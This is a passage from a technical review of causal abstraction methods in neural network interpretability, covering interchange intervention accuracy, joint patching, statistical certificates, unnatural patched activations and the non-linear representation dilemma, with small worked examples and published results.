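The map $\tau_U$ translates outside settings, which for a network are its inputs. Taking the minimum over these maps lets the modeller use the best one. The error is zero exactly when the high-level model is a τ-abstraction.

A single strange intervention can make this error large, so Beckers and colleagues also offer a milder version for probabilistic models. It averages over outside settings and over the low-level ways of carrying out each high-level intervention. For example, someone who sets a room to 70°F is unlikely to superheat one corner and freeze the rest, so that case gets little weight. The milder version still takes the maximum over high-level interventions.

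Geiger and colleagues let the researcher choose how to compare two high-level states, how likely each intervention is, and which statistic summarises the results. Interchange intervention accuracy is one measure that these choices can produce.

In their example, a low-level model adds two whole numbers, and a high-level model adds only multiples of 10. The abstraction map rounds every number down to a multiple of 10. For 17 and 5, the low-level sum is 22, which rounds down to 20, but the high-level model adds 10 and 0 and gets 10. The error is 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, and 0 otherwise. The worst-case error is therefore 10, and the mean error over the 100 pairs is 4.5, although no pair has an error of 4.5.

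### A network that fails only when two variables change

An average can even be perfect for a high-level model that is not modular. Consider a network with two binary inputs, two stored copies of them and one output:

$$P = x_1, \qquad Q = x_2, \qquad O = P \oplus Q \oplus \big[P \neq x_1 \text{ and } Q \neq x_2\big].$$

Here $\oplus$ (XOR) adds its inputs and gives 1 if the sum is odd, and the bracket is 1 if both conditions hold. The high-level model is simply $O = P \oplus Q$. On the input (0, 0), the two compare as follows:

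| Patch | $P$ | $Q$ | High-level prediction | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $P$ only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $Q$ only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A patch on one variable cannot make both conditions in the bracket true, so single patches score 100%. If an experimenter patches both variables, using base and source inputs that are independent and uniformly random, each copied value differs from the original half the time. Both therefore differ in a quarter of the patches. In that quarter, the network gives the opposite of the predicted answer, so the score is 75%.

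While $Q$ is at its natural value of 0, raising $P$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. If an experimenter sets $Q$ to 1, raising $P$ leaves the output at 1, although the high-level equation predicts a fall to 0. Intervening on $Q$ has changed how the output depends on $P$, which violates Woodward's second condition. The network's own equation for $O$ has not changed, but it also contains $x_1$ and $x_2$, which have no arrows to the output in the high-level model.

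Reporting the worst-case error instead of the average would not reveal this failure if the experimenter still patched one variable at a time, because the largest error would also be zero. The choice of interventions matters more here than the choice of statistic. Adding a few joint patches helps only a little. If they make up 10% of the patches, the score is 97.5%, which most researchers would consider a success.

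Tests of pairs can fail in the same way. Suppose a high-level model has ten binary variables and the network departs from it only when all ten change. Patching nine or fewer variables would never reveal the problem, and a random patch on all ten would reveal it once in 1,024 attempts on average. Testing whether two variables are modular with respect to each other therefore requires setting both, and passing that test doesn't show what happens when three are set. Beckers and colleagues allow interventions on any number of variables because only a joint intervention can distinguish two models when some variables act together.

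### Joint tests in published work

Most published scores for high-level variables come from patching one variable at a time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments mostly involve single variables, and that interactions between variables may make large, accurate groups harder to find. Joint tests are more common in work on network components, for example when researchers remove attention heads together with their backups.

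*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that even when a single component is patched, the usual estimate of its effect includes interaction effects, which measure how much that effect depends on the state of other components. In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, these interactions can hide or exaggerate a component's importance.

An interaction can be measured from four runs. If $f$ is the output, then

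$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(P\text{ only}) - f(Q\text{ only}) + f(\text{neither}).$$

*Finite Interaction Lens* (2026) applies this comparison to pairs of image regions in a model that processes images and text. The calculation involves subtraction among four outputs, so small rounding errors in each can hide the interaction. The paper's contribution is a more precise way to compute the interaction.

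The test of modularity is whether the network's interaction equals the one the high-level model predicts. A nonzero interaction does not by itself count against the high-level model, which also predicts one because XOR is not additive. In the table above, the network's interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, while the high-level model predicts $0 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -2$.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides a larger joint test. He trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units to recognise handwritten digits, then made smaller versions by removing or merging units in the second layer. Each trial ran the original and a smaller version on one image, swapped a random selection of the retained units for their values on another image, and checked whether the two networks gave the same answer. These are the results for versions with 256 units:

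| How the units were chosen | Each unit swapped with probability 0.1 | Each unit swapped with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept those whose activations vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merged units with learned linear maps | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Kept a random selection | 95.4% | 52.1% |

The average number of swapped units is about 26 in the first column of results and 128 in the second. The same smaller network can therefore look almost perfect or quite poor, depending on how many units the experimenter swaps at once. Some of the drop may come from mixing digits, since a layer that is half one digit and half another can easily be pushed towards a different answer.

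### What a certificate guarantees

Asiaee's main proposal is a method for measuring the uncertainty of such scores. A researcher first states which inputs and interventions the score averages over, and in what proportions. The score for each trial must lie between 0 and 1. The method then gives a range that contains the true average with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

The usual range is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of trials in advance. For $n$ trials and an error probability $\delta$, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

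$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

or 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 trials at 95% confidence. Researchers often check the score as they go and stop when it looks good, which makes a lucky result more likely. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that hold for every number of trials at once. The simplest version divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points by replacing $\delta$ with $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$. The margin at 1,000 trials then grows to 9.5 points.

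A more efficient version tests each possible average by placing imaginary bets against it. At 95% confidence, it rules a value out once the bets have multiplied the starting stake by 20. When results vary little, this takes far fewer trials than the simpler version. For the best network in the table, with a swap probability of 0.1, it needed 64 trials instead of 1,141 to certify an accuracy of at least 90%.

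Researchers may also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. To keep the average unbiased, Asiaee weights each trial by its probability under the stated distribution divided by its probability under the distribution actually used. In his experiments, this approach was more useful for finding failures than for certifying good scores.

The guarantee covers only the stated average. Asiaee says that it does not establish whether the score captures the mechanism or whether the high-level model has the right causal structure. In the XOR network, about 300 single patches without a failure would support the conclusion, at 95% confidence, that the single-patch score is at least 99%. That conclusion would be true, but the high-level model would still fail on a quarter of the joint patches.

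His tests on GPT-2's name-completion task show the same limit. Restoring circuits of 3, 7, 9, 11 or 13 heads in a disrupted run recovered between 96% and 97% of the original behaviour on average. All five circuits passed a 90% threshold within 118 trials, so we can't use a certificate at that level to tell which of them best describes the network.

### Failures in states that no input produces

Swapping many units at once can create activations that no ordinary input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common methods, including distributed alignment search, often do this. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They prove that this can happen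 unless the natural activations fill a box with sides parallel to the axes, in which any values that occur separately can also occur together.

Leaving the natural range is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the difference. It can mislead if it activates a hidden pathway, a normally inactive part of the network like the one in Makelov and colleagues' copying example. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a unit computes

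$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

The silent unit is 0 for all four natural activations, two from class A and two from class B. To turn a B into an A, an experimenter adds the class A average minus the class B average, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes the natural B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and raises the silent unit to 0.5. The network then outputs A as intended, but only because of the silent unit, which it never uses for a natural A.

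Grant and colleagues argue that whether such a state does harm depends on the claim under test. If a researcher claims only to describe how the network handles ordinary inputs, predictions about unnatural states are not evidence for or against the claim. A claim of modularity is stronger because it is about what happens under intervention. When $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, the XOR network never naturally produces $P = Q = 1$, as the joint patch does, or $P = 1$ and $Q = 0$, as a single patch does. A researcher who excused the joint failures because the states are unnatural would therefore have to discard the informative single-patch successes too.

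A better excuse for a failed prediction requires a second intervention that sets the high-level variables to the same values using more natural activations. If the prediction then holds, the first intervention was a poor translation, and the researcher can exclude activations like those it used from the abstraction map, which narrows the high-level model's claim. If the prediction fails again, that counts against the model. Sometimes no natural activation represents the required values, as may be true of a city in both Japan and Europe. Excluding unnatural activations then leaves the high-level equation untested for that combination.

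Grant and colleagues try to keep patched activations close to natural ones by training the search to match the average activation of inputs that have the intended values. In a small artificial task, this reduced a measure of the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. The method can be used only for combinations of values that occur in natural inputs. Grant and colleagues also warn that reducing the distance does not rule out an active hidden pathway.

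Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested that warning by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful interventions depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", the successful interventions that used a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than the other successful ones, so distance from the nearest natural activation was worse than chance at identifying them.

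Liu and Chen had more success by looking at later layers. They forced each later neuron back into its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, but much less reliably when only the combination of neurons was unnatural. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a subject-verb agreement task when Liu and Chen barred distributed alignment search from the directions that normally carry the answer.

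## Random networks that appear to implement any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses only rotations, so the abstraction maps it learns are fairly simple. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any function, then under five assumptions any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. In experiments, they matched an algorithm perfectly to untrained language models that could not do the task. A high-level model can therefore pass every interchange intervention, and so look modular, without describing anything the network computes.

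### Why a match always exists

Sutter and colleagues build the abstraction map in two steps. A one-to-one translation rewrites each layer's activations as the same number of new coordinates, and a second function computes each high-level variable from its own coordinates. The translation can be any one-to-one function, not just a rotation. The theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts and digital images can;
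- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- in every layer, some activations lead to each possible output without a tie;
- the network is deep and wide enough to give each high-level variable its own coordinate, in the right causal order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer;
- the network solves the task, so it gives the same answers as the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

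The theorem's assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely represents different inputs differently, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The assumption about outputs can fail for language models with large vocabularies, but this seems rare in practice. The theorem covers only interventions that copy values the network produces, either on some input or under other interventions of the same kind.

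A tiny network shows how the proof works. It stores two binary inputs and outputs the first:

$$h_1 = x_1, \qquad h_2 = x_2, \qquad o = 1 \text{ if } h_1 > \tfrac12, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

The algorithm gets the same answer by a pointless detour. It computes whether the inputs differ, and then undoes that step:

$$A = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad O = A \oplus x_2.$$

The network ignores $h_2$, so it never compares its inputs. We can still build a map that makes the algorithm fit:

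1. Number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 0 to 3, and translate the activations for each into its number written twice. For example, (1, 0) becomes (2, 2). Either coordinate alone now identifies the input.
2. Let the first coordinate stand for $A$. The numbers 0 and 3 mean that $A$ is 0, and 1 and 2 mean that it is 1.
3. To patch $A$, copy the first coordinate from source to base. With (1, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, the coordinates become (2, 3), which no input produces. The 2 means that $A$ is 1, and the 3 means that the base has $x_2 = 1$, so the algorithm's output is $1 \oplus 1 = 0$.
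4. Translate (2, 3) back into any unused activations that make the network output 0, such as (0, 0.11).

For a source numbered $s$ and a different base numbered $b$, the activations $(O, (4s + b)/100)$ always work, and each combination has different activations. The algorithm therefore predicts the network's output correctly for all 16 combinations of base and source. In the example, the base and source both begin with 1, and the network reads only the first value, yet the output changes to 0 as the algorithm predicts. The XOR is in the table for translating back, which the experimenter wrote.

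The general proof repeats these steps layer by layer. The spare coordinate in each layer preserves information about earlier variables, so the map can always determine what the algorithm would output next. There are always enough activations because the set of patched states is countable, while uncountably many activations lead to each output.

Checking that patched activations stay close to natural ones would not expose the trick. In the tiny network, every patched state lies within 0.14 of a state that some input produces.

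### Perfect scores from untrained models

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They compared individual neurons, rotations and non-linear translations. For the non-linear translations, they used a reversible neural network of adjustable size.

Sutter and colleagues first tested a trained three-layer network on the hierarchical equality task. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, much as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found. With a non-linear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, both for the model with two equalities and for the model with only the left one, so it no longer indicated where the network computes the equalities. The model that stores the first object's identity stayed near 50%, which is about chance, with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their mapping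 network was too small for this model, so matching any algorithm is harder in practice than in theory. In an untrained network, accuracy with the most complex map still exceeded 80%.

Sutter and colleagues used four language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the name-completion task. Their high-level model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names occur in the order ABAB, where the answer is B, or ABBA, where the answer is A.

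Before training, none of the four models could do the task, yet a non-linear translation of the middle layer gave an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% for all of them. After training, only the two larger models could do the task. Training lowered the interchange intervention accuracy for the two smaller models, perhaps because their activations had become too alike for the translation to separate.

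The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer translation network gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training. Translation networks with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later in training. Rotations approached perfect accuracy only at the end, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's.

The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The tiny network suggests why they still score so well. If base and source are the same input, the patch changes nothing, and the network gives its usual answer. If they differ, the patch creates a new combination of coordinates, and the translation can map it to whatever activations give the predicted output. A network that is wrong on every ordinary input could therefore be right on every patch that mixes two different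 inputs, so researchers should report ordinary accuracy alongside interchange intervention accuracy.

### Older loopholes in the definition of abstraction

Beckers and Halpern's stricter definitions already rule out two kinds of false match. Requiring a uniform transformation rules out the match between unrelated models when nobody intervenes on them. Deriving ω from τ rules out the match between a chain from $X_1$ to $X_2$ and a model with no arrow between them.

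Beckers and Halpern's remaining example adds a switch to an existing model. The other equations are unchanged when the switch is 1 and arbitrary when it is 0. If τ always gives the switch the value 1, the larger model is a uniform transformation of the original, even though it includes possibilities that the original lacks. They exclude this by requiring τ to reach every high-level state.

None of these repairs limits how complicated τ can be. Constructive abstraction comes closest, because it requires each high-level variable to have its own group of low-level variables. But an unrestricted translation can create suitable groups in almost any network.

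With such a translation, unrelated models can match again. The algorithm and the network must still give the same answers on ordinary inputs, but their intermediate steps can be very different. For example, one can copy a number while the other computes two XORs.

The modeller can also choose whether there is an arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$. Suppose one algorithm has $X_1 = x$, $X_2 = X_1$ and $O = X_2$, and another has $X_1 = x$, $X_2 = x$ and $O = X_2$. Both output $x$, so the theorem gives a map from the network to each. Setting $X_1$ changes the network's output under the first map but not under the second. Beckers and Halpern's repair works for each map separately, because τ determines ω, but a modeller who can choose any τ can still choose whether the arrow exists.

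If the switch is 1 on every input, an interchange intervention can only copy a 1, so it never tests the equations that apply when the switch is 0. This is true even if the map is a rotation.

### How many explanations fit one small network?

Several explanations can fit a network even if nobody translates its activations first. Méloux and colleagues counted them in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, and searched it in two ways:

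- **From circuit to algorithm.** They looked for sets of neurons and connections that compute XOR without the rest of the network, and found 85. They then looked for logic gates that fit the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total.
- **From algorithm to location.** Of 56 formulas for XOR, they tested two. They found 159 ways to assign the formulas' intermediate gates to groups of neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Both formulas fitted perfectly.

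The counts grew quickly with the size of the network. These are the medians for networks trained on a single logic gate:

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Circuit interpretations | Perfect assignments of an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

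These totals overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. A logic gate also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The counts fell when they trained a network on several gates at once, although the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates.

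They also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could similarly accept several explanations. But then a perfect score supports only the claim that a certain modular model can describe the network, not that the network is organised that way.

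### When two explanations count as the same

Some of these explanations may differ only in wording. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They use this definition to build a test that can compare two networks even when we don't know what either computes.

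The test creates variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks how well a linear function can convert the hidden activations of one variant into those of another. The score is 0 if variants of the same network are always more alike than variants of different networks, and 1 if they are no more alike.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers. They designed six methods for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once, and made 100 transformers for each method. Four methods sort the list, and two count its entries. Networks that used the same method scored high. Different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting methods.

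On the name-completion task, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families.

Sun and Toneva's test compares networks, so it can't choose between two explanations of a single network. It also depends on restricting the abstraction map. If any map were allowed, Sutter and colleagues' theorem would imply that all algorithms for a task have the same implementations, except for networks too small to implement some of them. By Sun and Toneva's principle, those algorithms would then all be equivalent. The test avoids this result by measuring similarity with linear functions, so that choice needs to be justified.

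### Is linearity a principled limit?

Allowing only linear maps excludes the XOR detour. Suppose the base is (0, 0). The algorithm predicts an output of 1 whether the source is (1, 0) or (0, 1), so each patch must raise $h_1$ from 0 to more than ½. A linear patch from (1, 1) adds those two effects together, so it raises $h_1$ above 1. The network then outputs 1, but the algorithm predicts 0.

There are also reasons for linearity besides blocking unwanted matches. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, so it can easily use information that lies along a direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call a similar argument from neuroscience a decent heuristic. They also report that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments,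 only rotations roughly followed what the model had learned.

This evidence supports linearity as a hypothesis about language models, but not as part of the definition of abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store symbols in a clearly non-linear way. A definition that required linear maps would imply that these networks have no variables for those symbols. Sutter and colleagues also lean towards linearity, but admit they can't justify this formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so linear maps, too, may partly learn the task.

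Linear maps also allow a milder version of the same trick. Let the inputs of the copying network be any two numbers, and let its output be $h_1$ itself. A rotation by 45° gives

$$S = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad D = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad o = \frac{S + D}{\sqrt2}.$$

According to this high-level model, the network adds its inputs, subtracts them and combines the results. The model correctly predicts the effect of every intervention on $S$ and $D$, even though the network only copies a number.

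A linear map can add but can't compute XOR. If an XOR appears under linear patches, the network's units must have computed it, but if a sum appears, the map may have computed it. So it would be better to require a map that can't perform the calculation the explanation attributes to the network. This requirement would make sense anyway, because an explanation of a network shouldn't depend on the experimenter's work. Even then, the network may not have learned the calculation. The random units of a wide, untrained layer happen to compute many functions, which may be why distributed alignment search beat chance on such layers.

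### New inputs, simpler maps and untrained controls

Testing the map on new inputs is easier to justify, since any explanation should predict cases beyond those used to construct it. But the choice of new inputs matters. Sutter and colleagues' high scores already came from held-out examples, yet accuracy was low when they tested the map on names that did not appear in training. We would expect this result if the map had memorised facts about particular names.

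The test limits what an experimenter can learn from a sample, but it does not refute the theorem, which guarantees a map that works for every input on the list. It is also little help for a logic gate, which has only four inputs. And some misleading maps do generalise. For the copying network, define

$$c = h_1 \text{ if } h_2 \leq \tfrac12, \qquad c = 1 - h_1 \text{ if } h_2 > \tfrac12,$$

and let $A$ be 1 if $c$ is above ½. Copying $c$ from source to base, while keeping the base's $h_2$, gives the output that the XOR detour predicts for all 16 combinations. It still works if noise of less than ½ disturbs each activation. This map needs no table, but to set $A$ the experimenter has to look at $h_2$ and decide whether to flip $h_1$, which is the XOR again.

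A limit on the map's complexity probably wouldn't exclude such a short rule. Complexity is still informative, since the trained 410-million-parameter model needed a simpler map than the untrained one. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers who trained classifiers to read information from activations had the same problem and never settled it.

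As a control, some of those researchers measured how well a classifier could memorise arbitrary labels. The equivalent here is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network, which is ordinary experimental practice and needs no theory of how networks store information. If the untrained network also scores 100%, as it did with the eight-layer translation, a perfect score for the trained network is no evidence of what it learned.

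### What makes a computational explanation substantive

Geiger, Harding and Icard define a system as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of a permitted translation of the system. They argue that which translations we permit should depend on what we want computational explanations to do.

In one of their examples, a circuit checks whether each of two pairs matches, stores the results as $B_1$ and $B_2$, and outputs whether they are equal. Another circuit stores whether the first pair matches as $D_1$ and computes the final answer, $D_2$, directly from all four inputs. The second circuit can be translated into the first by setting $B_1 = D_1$ and letting $B_2$ be 1 exactly when $D_1 = D_2$.

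But to set $B_1$ to 1 in the second circuit, the experimenter has to fix $D_1$ at 1 and also replace the equation for $D_2$ with one that compares only the second pair. The translated model is modular because each intervention includes a correction for its own side effect. Geiger, Harding and Icard raise the worry that such interventions may be too unnatural or complex to show that a system implements an algorithm.

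They then turn to representation, since computational explanations usually assume that internal states stand for something. A state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the state can sometimes be wrong. The requirement of use rules out the untrained language models for a good independent reason, namely that a model that can't do the task isn't using any information to do it.

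The requirement is less decisive for the copying network. If we hold $h_1$ fixed and change $h_2$, the value of $x_1 \oplus x_2$ stored in the layer changes but the output doesn't, so the network seems not to use it. If we hold $h_2$ fixed and change $c$, the output does change. Whether the network uses the XOR therefore depends on which variables we hold fixed, and so on the map we were trying to assess. Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise this dependence, noting that an algorithmic description helps determine which variables are relevant and that looser limits on the map may allow too many claims about representation.

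They suggest exploring these problems in connection with generalisation and prediction. This favours comparing whole explanations, each a high-level model with its map, over banning a class of maps. For the copying network, "the output is $h_1$" predicts the result of overwriting either neuron or both. The XOR detour needs an extra variable and a non-linear map but predicts nothing more, so the simpler explanation is better, as it would be in any other science. A non-linear map is justified if it yields correct predictions that simpler maps miss, as with the two values whose slots depended on a switch. Such comparisons can still end in a tie. In Méloux and colleagues' networks, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation.
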